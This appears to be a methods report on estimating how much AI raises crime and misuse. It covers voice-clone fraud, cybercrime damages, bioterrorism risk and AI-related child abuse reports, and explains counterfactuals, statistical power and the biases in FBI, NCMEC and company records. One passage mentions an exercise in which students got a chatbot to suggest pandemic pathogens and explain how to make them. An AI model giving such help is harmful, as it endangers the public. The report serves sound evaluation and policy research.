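# Measuring the effect of AI on crime and other misuse when the harm cannot ethically be induced

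## What misuse uplift is and why it cannot be produced on purpose

Misuse uplift is the difference between the harm that occurs with a given AI model available and the harm that would have occurred without it. Most of the concern is about generative AI, which produces text, images, speech or computer code on request. Criminals already use it. *AI crime*, Maras's overview for the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, lists cloned voices, sexual abuse imagery of children and fake websites that steal personal details. Maras writes that "we don't really know" how common all this is, because countries share no standard way of defining or recording AI crime.

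Governments and AI companies still have to decide which models may go on the market and with what safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes that they set limits based on expected harm, and it models the harm AI adds separately from the harm that would occur without AI. Estimating that added harm from real crime is hard for reasons criminologists know well. The behaviour is rare or hidden, and it hurts people, so researchers may not cause it to study it.

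An uplift figure is a comparison between what happened and what would have happened if the AI model, or AI in general, had not been available. Nobody can observe the second case, called the counterfactual, so every estimate of uplift depends on an argument about what it would have been.

One example is grandparent fraud, in which a caller pretends to be a grandchild who has had an accident or been jailed, and asks for money. Maras describes victims who thought they heard a relative in distress, in cases where AI voice cloning is suspected. In a hypothetical country, this fraud succeeds 2,640 times a year and costs victims \$14.52 million. If nobody had AI, it would succeed 2,000 times and cost \$10 million. The misuse uplift is the difference, 640 frauds or \$4.52 million a year. All figures for this country, here and later, are invented.

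Researchers disagree about what "uplift" means, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects contradictory definitions. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute asks how AI might help bad actors carry out harmful tasks in the real world, while OpenAI has used the term for changes in performance from one model version to the next. Researchers can therefore report uplift in RAND's or OpenAI's sense even if their data include no victims.

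### Capability, use and case counts

Three other figures are often reported in place of uplift. One is capability, or what a model can do. If a cloned voice fools eight in ten listeners in a test, the test shows how convincing the voice is. It doesn't show whether fraudsters use cloning or whether grandparents send them money.

The share of offenders who use AI is also different from misuse uplift. Suppose 600 of the country's 1,100 grandparent fraudsters use AI. Some of them may earn no more than they did before, and a survey of their habits would not reveal this.

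Case counts mislead most easily because they look like a measure of harm. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,640 successful frauds involved a cloned voice. A newspaper would report 1,800 AI frauds, nearly three times the true uplift of 640. Most of those callers would have succeeded anyway by using their own voice and blaming a bad line. Case counts can also understate uplift, because when AI only drafts the script or sorts the phone numbers, the victim doesn't notice and the case is recorded as ordinary fraud.

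*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts the evidence on malicious use into three stages. The first, plausibility, is whether a system can serve the malicious purpose even once. The second, performance, is how reliably it does so, at what cost, and with what advantage over other tools. The third, observed use, is whether people use it this way in practice, and if so who, how often and in what form. For grandparent fraud, the evidence would be one convincing voice clone, then a comparison of clones with human impersonators, then evidence from actual calls.

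The last stage matters because forecasts of misuse can be wrong. Goldstein and Sastry recall that US government analysts in the 1980s feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police. But observed use, such as the 1,800 calls with cloned voices, does not establish uplift without a counterfactual.

In *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure impact, all through one-off experiments on narrow topics. Lai and colleagues think harm from scams is easier to measure than most other harms because authorities have a baseline from tracking losses before generative AI arrived.

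### Four links between a tool and a loss

Total harm is easier to reason about in pieces. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the harm from cyberattacks into four factors, which carry over directly to fraud:

harm = number of offenders × attempts per offender × chance of success × harm per success

AI can affect every link. Chatbots let people who speak the victim's language poorly become scammers, which adds offenders. Automated dialling and speech let each offender make more calls. A cloned voice makes a call more likely to succeed, and a well-managed conversation afterwards can extract a second payment. Defenders such as banks can also use AI to stop suspicious transfers, which lowers the chance of success. The table shows four versions of the invented country.

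| | Nobody has AI | Only offenders have AI | Only banks have AI | Both have AI (the actual world) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Calls per offender per year | 500 | 600 | 500 | 600 |
| Chance that a call succeeds | 0.40% | 0.50% | 0.32% | 0.40% |
| Loss per success | \$5,000 | \$5,500 | \$5,000 | \$5,500 |
| Total loss | \$10.00m | \$18.15m | \$8.00m | \$14.52m |

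When only offenders have AI, no link rises by more than a quarter, but the total rises by more than four fifths because the increases multiply. The chance that a call succeeds is the same in the actual world as in the world without AI, so a researcher who tracked only that rate would find no change, even though losses had risen by 45 percent.

Murray and colleagues built nine such models of cyberattack. For each they set a baseline with little or no use of AI, then estimated how every factor shifts as AI systems score higher on hacking tests. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise across the models. However, the estimated shifts are judgements from nine human experts, who worked on only one of the scenarios, and from language models prompted to act as experts. Murray and colleagues advise against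 basing decisions on the exact numbers. The human experts' estimates also varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chance of success. The chance of success is the easiest factor to imitate in a laboratory, so experiments are harder to run on the factors where the estimates varied most.

### Compared with what?

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it tries to estimate. It specifies the effect, what causes it, the outcome, the population, and the comparison. The comparison is the part studies most often leave vague, and it can change the answer more than any error in the data.

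The same country can have several correct uplift figures, depending on which AI is removed and who loses it. Suppose the maker of the most popular voice-cloning model withdraws it. Offenders move to rival models that are nearly as good, and losses fall from \$14.52 million to \$14 million, so the model's uplift over its rivals is \$0.52 million. Suppose instead that offenders lose all generative AI and fall back on web search, bought scripts and their own voices, while the banks keep their AI screening. Losses fall to \$8 million, so the uplift of AI over web search is \$6.52 million. If everyone loses AI, the banks lose their screening too, and the uplift is the \$4.52 million of the original example.

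In 2023 a widely noticed preprint described how MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. As Goldstein and Sastry point out, the exercise did not test whether the chatbot helped more than tools such as Google, so it could not show what the chatbot added.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A company about to release a model has reason to compare it with those already on sale, but a government that wants to know how much AI costs its pensioners needs to compare against a world without AI. The first comparison is misleading when used to answer the second question. Many AI developers now judge their systems by marginal risk, the difference in risk from a baseline they choose, which may be a competitor's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk can rise undetected when the baseline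 keeps moving. If ten successive models each added $500,000 of fraud to what their rivals already allowed, each would look harmless on release, but together they would add $5 million.

### Why nobody may run the direct experiment

The ideal study would be simple to design. Researchers would recruit 200 people who already run grandparent scams, give a voice-cloning tool to 100 of them chosen at random, and count each group's victims after a year. Random assignment would make the two groups otherwise alike, so a large difference in the number of victims could be attributed to the tool.

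The grandparents bear the risk in this study, but they never agreed to take part. The *Belmont Report* (1979), the basic American statement of research ethics, requires that people enter research voluntarily and with adequate information. Researchers may withhold some information only if the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal and, where appropriate, they explain themselves afterwards. Losing one's savings is more than a minimal risk, and warning the grandparents beforehand would keep the fraud from working. Researchers could repay the money, but the grandparents still would not have consented, and repayment would not undo the harm of sexual abuse or a terrorist attack.

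The *Belmont Report* allows benefits to society, such as the knowledge gained from a trial, to count towards justifying harm to subjects, and sometimes to be enough, provided that researchers protect the subjects' rights. In this trial they would not. In the Federal Judicial Center's *Experimentation in the Law* (1981), a committee of judges, lawyers and scholars set a stricter standard for experiments within the justice system. It held that benefits to other people count for much less in justifying a harm than benefits to the person harmed, and that no one should use a harmful method when a less harmful one could reasonably produce the same information. The grandparents would gain nothing from the trial, and less harmful methods exist.

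Criminologists run randomised trials even though the control group may miss out on a useful treatment. They justify this by pointing out that nobody knows before the trial whether the treatment is useful. That justification fails for the fraud trial, because strangers lose money if the cloning tool works and gain nothing if it does not. Weisburd (2000), in *Randomized Experiments in Criminal Justice Policy*, lists conditions that make trials easier to justify and carry out, including that the subjects pose a less serious threat to community safety. Active fraudsters given a better tool do not fit this condition well. The risk of harm to the community can deter researchers from randomising even when the aim is to reduce offending. According to *Does Treatment for Sexual Offending Work?*, it is one reason why many evaluations of such treatment are not randomised.

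The law is another obstacle. In many legal systems, a person who knowingly supplies a tool for a fraud is an accomplice to it, even if they do so for funded research. The *Menlo Report* adapts the Belmont principles to computer security research and adds a separate principle of respect for law and the public interest. Goldstein and Sastry likewise conclude that the most informative experiment on propaganda, giving a Russian-backed influence operation the new AI system, would clearly be unethical.

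### What remains permissible

Simpson (2024), in *Experimental Methods in Criminology*, discusses variables that researchers cannot manipulate because doing so would be impossible, unethical or illegal. No one may force police officers into misconduct to see what follows, for example. If such a change happens by itself, however, researchers may study its effects. Other indirect methods give up on measuring the whole effect and settle for one part of it. An investigator of grandparent fraud may:

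- Count the records that police, hotlines, banks and AI companies already keep. These miss the dark figure, the offences that happen but never enter official records. A grandparent who is ashamed of having paid may tell nobody.
- Ask people. Surveys reach victims who never went to the police, and some offenders will talk about their work.
- Estimate the unseen, for instance by using the overlap between two incomplete lists of fraudsters to work out how many appear on neither.
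- Read the traces that offenders leave in forums, leaked chats and software.
- Test a harmless stand-in, as laboratory uplift trials do when volunteers attempt a safe task with or without AI.
- Compare offenders with similar people who did not offend, and see whether the offenders had used AI more.
- Use changes in access that somebody else caused, such as an outage or a ban, while allowing for substitution, the offenders' switch to another tool, model, target or offence.
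- Randomise protection. A bank that can afford to give extra call-back checks to only half its older customers may choose them by lot. Weisburd's conditions favour such a trial, because it adds resources and there are not enough for everyone.

Each route yields a different kind of evidence, which methodologists judge by several kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Reports of AI voice fraud, for example, are a weak measure of actual AI voice fraud if frightened victims cannot tell a cloned voice from an actor's. Internal validity is whether the effect is causal. If losses rise after a voice-cloning tool comes out, the cause may be a leak of phone numbers in the same month. External validity is whether a finding carries over to other people and settings, here real offenders and their victims. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized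 Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds statistical conclusion validity, which is whether the data are plentiful and precise enough to support the claim.

A gain in one kind often means a loss in another. Simpson credits laboratory experiments with the tightest control over causes, but notes that their stakes are arguably trivial and their participants sometimes new to the subject. A student who reads a scam script to another student in a laboratory doesn't risk arrest or take anyone's savings. Bank records cover real fraud, but the effect of AI is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changed that year, from the price of phone calls to the latest police campaign.

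## Choosing an outcome and checking whether a change in it could be seen

An investigator who wants to compare fraud before and after a voice-cloning tool came out must first choose an outcome, such as the total money lost to fraud, the number of successful grandparent scams, or the share of scam calls that succeed. The outcome has to occur often enough, and be measured well enough, for the effect of AI to stand out from ordinary ups and downs. A short calculation before any data collection can show that a planned study has little chance of detecting that effect.

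### How many events a comparison needs

Suppose the investigator counts events in two periods of equal length, one before offenders had the tool and one after. The counts will differ by chance even if the tool has no effect. If events occur independently, the standard deviation of a count, its typical distance from the expected value, is the square root of that value. A count with an expected value of 100 is usually within about 10 of it. The standard deviation of the difference between the two counts is the square root of their expected sum.

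Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of announcing a change, in either direction, when there is none. This is a two-sided 5 percent test. They also want 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting the change if it is real. Both conditions hold when the expected difference is 2.8 times its standard deviation (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power). Let E be the number of events expected in the first period and R the second period's rate divided by the first's. The expected difference is then (R − 1)E, its standard deviation is √((R + 1)E), and solving for E gives:

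E = 7.84 × (R + 1) / (R − 1)²

For a 20 percent rise, R is 1.2 and E is 431. For a doubling E is 23.5, or about 25 with a small margin. *Sample Size Requirements for Comparison of Rates*, a table from Smith and Morrow's 1991 handbook on field trials against tropical diseases, includes these values:

| Change in the rate | Events needed in the first period, 80% power | Events needed in the first period, 90% power |
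|---|---|---|
| 10% rise | 1,646 | 2,205 |
| 20% rise | 431 | 577 |
| 40% rise | 118 | 158 |
| Doubling | 23.5 | 31.5 |
| Fivefold rise | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Detecting a 10 percent rise takes nearly four times as many events as detecting a 20 percent rise. In the invented country of the previous section, AI raised successful grandparent frauds from 2,000 to 2,640 a year, or 32 percent. Detecting that rise takes about 178 frauds in the first period, so a complete national count would be more than enough. A town with 20 such frauds a year would need nine years of records from before the tool and nine from after.

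Detecting a rise is also easier than measuring its size precisely. A study that counted 431 events in its first period and then found a rise of exactly 20 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 6 to 36 percent. That interval may be enough to show that harm rose, but not whether it rose by more than a regulator's limit.

Real crimes often come in clusters, so an investigator needs more of them to detect a change. In one campaign, a gang may work through a stolen list of phone numbers and defraud five people in a week. If every campaign has five victims, the investigator needs 431 campaigns, or about 2,150 frauds, to detect a 20 percent rise. If half the campaigns have one victim and half have nine, the average is still five, but the investigator needs about 3,500 frauds because a few large campaigns can shift the total. Financial losses present the same problem, since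 one victim who loses a house can lose more than a hundred victims who each lose a month's pension.

Shifting trends are a bigger problem, because extra events may not help. The formula is valid only if the rate would have stayed the same without AI. If fraud typically drifts by 5 percent of its level between the two periods for unrelated reasons, such as cheaper phone calls, the number of events needed to detect a 20 percent rise roughly doubles, to about 850. If the typical drift exceeds about 7 percent, no number of events is enough, because counting more events does not separate the drift from the effect of AI. The investigator then needs more periods, or a comparison group that experienced the same drift without the tool.

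### Attacks too rare to count

One possible outcome is a biological attack by terrorists or other non-state actors that kills at least 100 people. We assume there has been none in 50 years, which fits the record. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, counted 123 events involving biological agents from 1990 to 2020, including plans and threats, with 19 deaths. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites an earlier count of 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014, of which only the American anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone.

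Fifty years without an attack are still consistent with a considerable yearly risk. If the chance of an attack is p each year, the chance of 50 years without one is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.06. Statisticians use a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three. After n years without an event, the upper 95 percent limit on the yearly chance is about 3/n. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that have not appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns them not to read zero detected cases as zero risk, and to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for cases.

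At 0.06 attacks a year, it would take 417 years to reach 25 expected attacks. To detect a doubling, the investigator would need that long without AI and another 417 years with it. The true wait is probably longer, because 0.06 is the upper limit. Ten years with a new model would provide little evidence of its effect. If the model had doubled the rate to 0.12, there would still be a 30 percent chance of no attacks in that time, compared with 55 percent if it had changed nothing.

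Published forecasts put the risk well below that limit. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic at 0.15 percent, rising to 1.0 percent if future AI could coach people through the laboratory work and planning. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities.

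These are large relative increases, but attack counts can neither confirm nor refute them. Righetti's increase is nearly sevenfold, so the formula requires only about two events in the first period. At 0.15 percent a year, two events would take more than 1,200 years. The record of the past 50 years can't distinguish the two rates either, because the chance of no such attack in that time is 93 percent at the lower rate and 61 percent at the higher one.

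A broader definition gives more events, though they say less about the feared attack. *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*, which discusses emergency preparedness, lists attacks with hundreds or thousands of injured:

- 751 people in Oregon in 1984, from salad bars contaminated with salmonella
- 500 in Matsumoto in 1994 and 5,500 in Tokyo in 1995, from the nerve agent sarin
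- 1,500 in Kirkuk in 2016, from rockets carrying mustard gas

If those four were the only such attacks in 50 years, collecting 25 would still take about three centuries. Counting every biological plot, threat and attack, as Tin and colleagues did, gives four a year, so collecting 25 would take about six years. But two fifths of their biological events involved ricin, a poison that does not spread from person to person, so a doubling of ricin plots would be weak evidence about the risk of an epidemic.

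Smaller attacks may still help to estimate the baseline. Clauset and Woodard (2014), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, note that the sizes of terrorist attacks worldwide follow a surprisingly smooth distribution, and suggest that the frequency of much less severe attacks may therefore yield accurate estimates of the chance of very large ones. This method is harder to apply to misuse uplift because AI could change the distribution itself. If a model removed a technical barrier to the worst attacks, the number of stabbings and small bombings might not change, and an extrapolation from them would miss the increased risk.

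### Harm that is common but badly measured

Cybercrime, by contrast, provides plenty of events to count, but the harm is hard to add up. The FBI's complaint centre alone received nearly 860,000 complaints in 2024. Published totals for the harm range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions.

Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) tried to establish a better baseline in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a March report from the non-profit research organisation GovAI. They surveyed 27 estimates, 20 of which they had roughly calculated themselves from other people's data. One of the highest, from a 2018 RAND model, was \$22.5 trillion, or about 22 percent of world output. The model took the losses of companies whose incidents were serious enough to enter a commercial database and applied them to every company in the same sector.

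Lukosiute and colleagues added three components for their own estimate. Two start from victim surveys, which avoid some of the under-reporting in police figures, and the third starts from market research on security spending.

| Component | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and public bodies: money lost and cost of response | \$726 per UK business × 3 × 1.4 million businesses × 1.8 × 32 | about \$200bn |
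| Individuals: money lost | \$49 per US adult × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million adults × 3.8 | about \$200bn |
| Additional spending on defence | \$200bn ÷ 2 | about \$100bn |

The total is about \$500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from \$100 billion to \$1 trillion. It leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and the distress of victims.

The estimate relies on judgement mostly in its multipliers. The \$726 is the cost of the worst incident of the year, averaged over all UK businesses, including those that had none. Lukosiute and colleagues assume that all of a year's incidents together cost three times as much as the worst one. They also consider two extremes. If only the worst incident costs anything, the multiplier is 1 and the business component would be about \$60 billion. If all of the roughly 20 attacks on a typical affected business cost as much as the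 worst, the multiplier is 20 and the component would be about \$1.2 trillion, which would put the total above the upper end of the interval.

The factor 1.8 extends the figure from private companies to the whole UK economy, and the factor 32 extends it to the world, assuming that cybercrime is proportional to economic output. The factor 3.8 extends the figure for American individuals to the world on the same assumption. Countries differ in their defences and in how attractive they are to criminals, so the assumption could make the estimate too high or too low. Halving the \$200 billion of security spending is another guess, meant to avoid counting the cost of responding to incidents twice.

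For individuals, 1.25 adjusts for inflation and 0.30 is the share of cybercrime that the American survey covered. The study's calculation uses 30 percent, but its table of inputs lists 14 percent, and according to its discussion, the share fell from 30 percent in 2019 to 14 percent in 2024 as investment and cryptocurrency fraud grew. With 14 percent, the individual component would be about \$440 billion and the total about \$740 billion. This total is still inside the interval, but the correction is more than twice the size of the AI effect that the baseline is meant to help assess.

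That effect is \$100 billion, a level of damage some AI companies have used to define catastrophic harm. On the central estimate, AI would have to raise cybercrime damage by about 20 percent to reach it. Reaching the \$1 billion limit in California's law on advanced AI would require an increase of only 0.2 percent. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete and ambiguous to detect such increases directly.

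They attribute this partly to the wide margin of error, but a wide margin alone would not hide a rise. If victims always reported exactly one offence in ten, a 20 percent rise in offences would produce a 20 percent rise in reports, and we could measure it without knowing the true total. But the error changes over time. The head of the FBI's complaint centre estimated that 10 to 12 percent of American victims complained in 2016. A move from the bottom of that range to the top would raise complaints by 20 percent even if the number of crimes stayed the same. Loss records from before generative AI are therefore a useful baseline only if reporting habits and definitions have stayed much the same since.

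The damage total also includes what companies spend on security. If news of AI hacking leads them to spend \$20 billion more, measured damage rises by \$20 billion even if fewer of them fall victim as a result. Lukosiute and colleagues propose tracking signs of AI use in a representative set of cybercrimes, such as AI-written code in malicious software, instead of using the total to measure AI's effect. A standing panel of experts would judge whether the combined uplift has passed a limit.

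### Which outcome to choose

An investigator can measure total harm, one narrow type of offence, or one link in the chain from offender to loss. A workable rule is to choose the broadest outcome that passes two checks. First, the available period must contain as many events as the formula requires, after allowing for clustering. Second, changes unrelated to AI, in either the offence or its recording, must typically stay well below a third of the expected effect, because the effect has to be 2.8 times the noise.

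Total harm comes first because it is closest to what a government wants to know and accounts for substitution. It often fails the checks because AI's effect is a small share of the total. Suppose the invented country has 100,000 successful frauds of all kinds a year without AI, and AI adds only the 640 grandparent frauds. Total fraud rises by 0.64 percent. Detecting that rise takes about 384,000 frauds in the first period, nearly four years' worth, and unrelated drift of even a quarter of one percent would hide it.

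A change in grandparent fraud alone would be easy to detect, since there are 2,000 cases and 178 are enough, provided that unrelated drift stays well below 11 percent. But if the 640 extra frauds came from offenders who had given up romance scams, the investigator would report an uplift even though total fraud had not changed. A narrow outcome should therefore include the offences that the same people could most easily switch to.

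When no type of offence passes the check, as with mass-casualty attacks, researchers can measure only a single link in the chain leading to harm, such as the chance that a volunteer completes a safe laboratory task. They can observe such a link hundreds of times, but it can stay flat while losses rise, as the chance of success did in the invented country. The investigator should pick the link that AI is most likely to change and report the result as an effect on that link. Estimating harm from that effect requires figures for all the other links.

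## Counting from police, hotline and company records

The cheapest way to start is usually to count the records that police forces, hotlines and AI companies already keep. But an offence committed with the help of AI is counted as an AI offence only if someone notices it, recognises that AI played a part, and reports it, and a clerk or the reporting form then puts it in a category for AI.

### From an offence to a record

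Some cases drop out at every step, so the recorded count is a product:

recorded AI offences = true AI offences × chance that someone notices × chance that they recognise the AI × chance that they report it × chance of correct coding

Each probability applies only to the cases that passed the previous step. In the invented country, 1,800 successful grandparent frauds a year involve a cloned voice. The table shows how many of them remain at each step on the way to the police statistics, in an ordinary year and in the year after a television campaign about voice cloning.

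| | Ordinary year | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Successful frauds with a cloned voice | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| The victim notices the fraud (80%) | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| The victim recognises the cloned voice (25%, then 50%) | 360 | 720 |
| The victim reports it (25%) | 90 | 180 |
| The police code it as AI fraud (80%) | 72 | 144 |

The recorded count doubles even though fraudsters cloned no more voices than before. Smaller changes also multiply when they coincide, so if recognition, reporting and coding each improved by a fifth, the count would rise by 73 percent.

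The count can also fall while the crime grows. Suppose voice clones became so good that only one victim in eight recognised them. Even if the number of voice-clone frauds rose by half, the police would record 54 instead of 72.

The formula leaves out false positives, which are frauds that the police record as AI fraud although the caller used no AI. The other 840 successful callers used their own voices. If a tenth of the victims who notice those frauds wrongly suspect a clone, the police record 13 extra cases of AI fraud. If the campaign doubles that share, they record 27 extra cases.

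An investigator who knew all four chances could estimate the true count by dividing the recorded count by their product. For the ordinary year, that is 72 divided by 0.04, or 1,800. But the records don't contain these chances, so the investigator has to get them from another source, such as a survey of victims.

### The FBI's first count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) first included losses from AI-related scams in its 2025 figures, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints (2.2 percent) as AI related. These complaints account for \$893 million of the \$20.9 billion in reported losses (4.3 percent).

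A complaint gets this label if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the offender in a labeled complaint may not have used AI. For example, a victim may suspect a cloned voice because of something on the news. The definition also covers cases in which AI was only the bait, such as a fake investment site that promises profits from AI trading software. Investment fraud makes up \$632 million of the AI-related losses, or 71 percent, so the total depends heavily on how many of those cases involved AI only as bait.

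The label also misses AI use that victims cannot detect. In business email compromise, fraudsters pose as an executive or a supplier to redirect a company's payment. The FBI points out that chatbots can quickly write official-sounding emails, yet only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about this fraud mention AI. That could mean that few of these fraudsters use AI, or that victims can't tell when it wrote the email.

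The FBI favours the second explanation for investment fraud. Total losses to such fraud exceeded \$8 billion, and the FBI takes the gap between this and the \$632 million as evidence that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved. That may be true, but the gap could also exist because most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

The published breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints, even though the FBI states that the AI label becomes available only after someone has selected a type. Readers cannot tell what the alleged offence was in the other two fifths.

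Scaling the figure up does not solve these problems. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated \$148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America put losses to AI fraud in 2025 at \$6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's AI figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total, so it appears to have used the same multiplier throughout. Such a multiplier can account for victims who never complained, if victims of AI fraud complain as often as others, but it does not correct for victims who failed to recognise AI or wrongly suspected it.

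One year of data cannot show a trend. A higher figure for 2026 would be hard to interpret, because victims have since heard more about AI fraud and analysts have had more practice applying the label.

### How a hotline's AI count reached 1.5 million

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the American hotline for child sexual exploitation. US technology companies must report to it any child sexual abuse imagery they become aware of. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

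Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. It had scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train its AI models. Its tool compared a digital fingerprint of each file, called a hash, with those of known abuse images, and was set to accept loose matches so that it would miss as little as possible. Amazon said none of the reported material was AI-generated, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

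Amazon staff later reviewed the 1,098,047 reports from this scan, confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 99.60 percent as false positives. Even the confirmed reports were about known abuse images already on the web, which Amazon found while building an AI product, and not about crimes committed with AI.

Even a fairly accurate tool can produce this many false positives when it scans billions of files and nearly all of them are innocent, as Amazon's did. If Amazon scanned two billion files, the tool would have produced this many by wrongly flagging about one innocent file in 1,800. Any company that scans millions of ordinary conversations for the few that involve a crime faces the same problem.

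In July 2025 the *New York Times* put the number of AI-related reports for the first half of the year at 485,000, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Pfefferkorn, at Stanford, later calculated in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78 percent of those reports involved no AI-generated imagery, because Amazon had submitted 380,000 of them. By then the press release for a Senate bill had cited the article.

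Pfefferkorn partly blames the CyberTipline's reporting form, which has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Officially, a tick means the company believes the file is AI-generated. In practice, companies have also ticked it when they found real abuse images in training data, when a user typed a request for abuse imagery, and when a user uploaded an existing abuse image to an AI tool. Unless the company adds an explanation in a text box, readers of the report can't tell these cases apart. Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC for a form that specifies what AI did in each case. NCMEC replied that it was working on more detailed reporting, but that any form depends on what companies choose to enter. Amazon, for example, had supplied neither the files nor their hashes.

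NCMEC has since published a breakdown of the other AI-related reports from 2025:

| What the report concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Abuse imagery that companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated abuse imagery | 7,000+ |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt to try to generate abuse imagery | 30,000+ |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no prompt in the report | 145,000+ |
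| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | 133,000+ |

A later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the 2025 total as "more than 400,000", which is roughly the earlier total without Amazon's 1.1 million reports. It also gives a higher count, more than 200,000, for reports in which NCMEC doesn't know what AI did, which is about half of the new total.

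The clearest category, users who generated or possessed AI-made imagery, contains about 7,000 reports, or half a percent of the original 1.5 million. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a broader figure of 182,000 reports in which offenders possessed, generated or tried to generate such imagery. Four fifths of these come from the category with no prompt, so those reports do not include what the user asked the tool to do.

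It would also be wrong to dismiss the increase as an illusion. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributed some 400,000 AI-related reports to sources other than Amazon. Two months earlier, in January 2026, Pfefferkorn had written that there never was a massive increase in AI-generated abuse imagery, relying partly on an NCMEC official who had told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon sent AI-related reports in "really, really small volumes". The official's statement is hard to reconcile with the 400,000 reports.

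Companies also overlook AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos in the reports as AI-generated, while the companies had marked only about 11,000. The companies' labels overstated AI in another part of the data, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

A change in the law can have just as large an effect. Platforms submitted 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after a new law had made such reports compulsory. NCMEC attributes the twelvefold rise to the law and considers the higher number more realistic. Anyone using these records to measure AI's effect on trafficking would have to separate that effect from a rise many times larger than most plausible effects of AI.

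### Why checking every image is not enough

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, avoids many of these problems because its analysts assess the imagery themselves. They also search for it instead of waiting for companies to send it. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, 491 reports in 2025 contained realistic AI-generated abuse imagery, up from 193 in 2024.

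Other units give very different trends. The 2025 reports contained 8,029 criminal images and videos. The IWF's two-year total of 15,036 implies about 7,000 in 2024, so the number of files rose by only about 15 percent. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so still images must have fallen by about a third, to the 4,512 that Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives for 2025. In the first half of 2026 alone, analysts found 6,310 still images.

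The IWF suggests that offenders may have moved from images to video as free video models became available. It also warns that the number of videos it records depends on where its analysts search and what the public sends in. If the analysts spent more of the year on sites that host videos, the figures would also shift toward video.

AI-generated images are also getting harder to recognize. Analysts used to spot them by their overly polished look, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this no longer worked in 2025. As models improve, even trained analysts may put more AI images in the ordinary category. The recorded number of AI images would then grow more slowly than the true number, and the undercount would be largest for the most capable models.

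### What AI companies record

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports about people they have caught using their models for fraud, hacking or propaganda. Like arrest records, these reports reflect both how much misuse there is and how hard the companies look for it.

Unlike victims and the police, an AI company can see the offender's requests and the model's replies, sometimes over weeks, so nobody has to guess whether AI played a part. For fraud, that guess is otherwise the least reliable step in measuring AI's role. But the company sees only its own service, so it misses offenders who use a rival's model or run a freely downloadable one on their own computers. It also usually cannot tell whether the offender sent the email the model wrote or whether anyone paid. Some requests look harmless as well, since a request for a worried letter from a grandson to his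 grandmother could come from a fraudster, a novelist or a real grandson.

The company's detection systems pick out some accounts, and then its staff choose a few cases to publish. New or alarming techniques make better case studies than routine scam scripts. The company also has reason to publish cases that make its safeguards look effective, and little reason to publish those it discovered only after the damage was done.

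Outsiders cannot check how many accounts a company examined, how many it closed by mistake, or whether the model's answers helped offenders. They also cannot compare numbers between companies, since one may count each account as a case while another counts a network of several hundred accounts as a single case.

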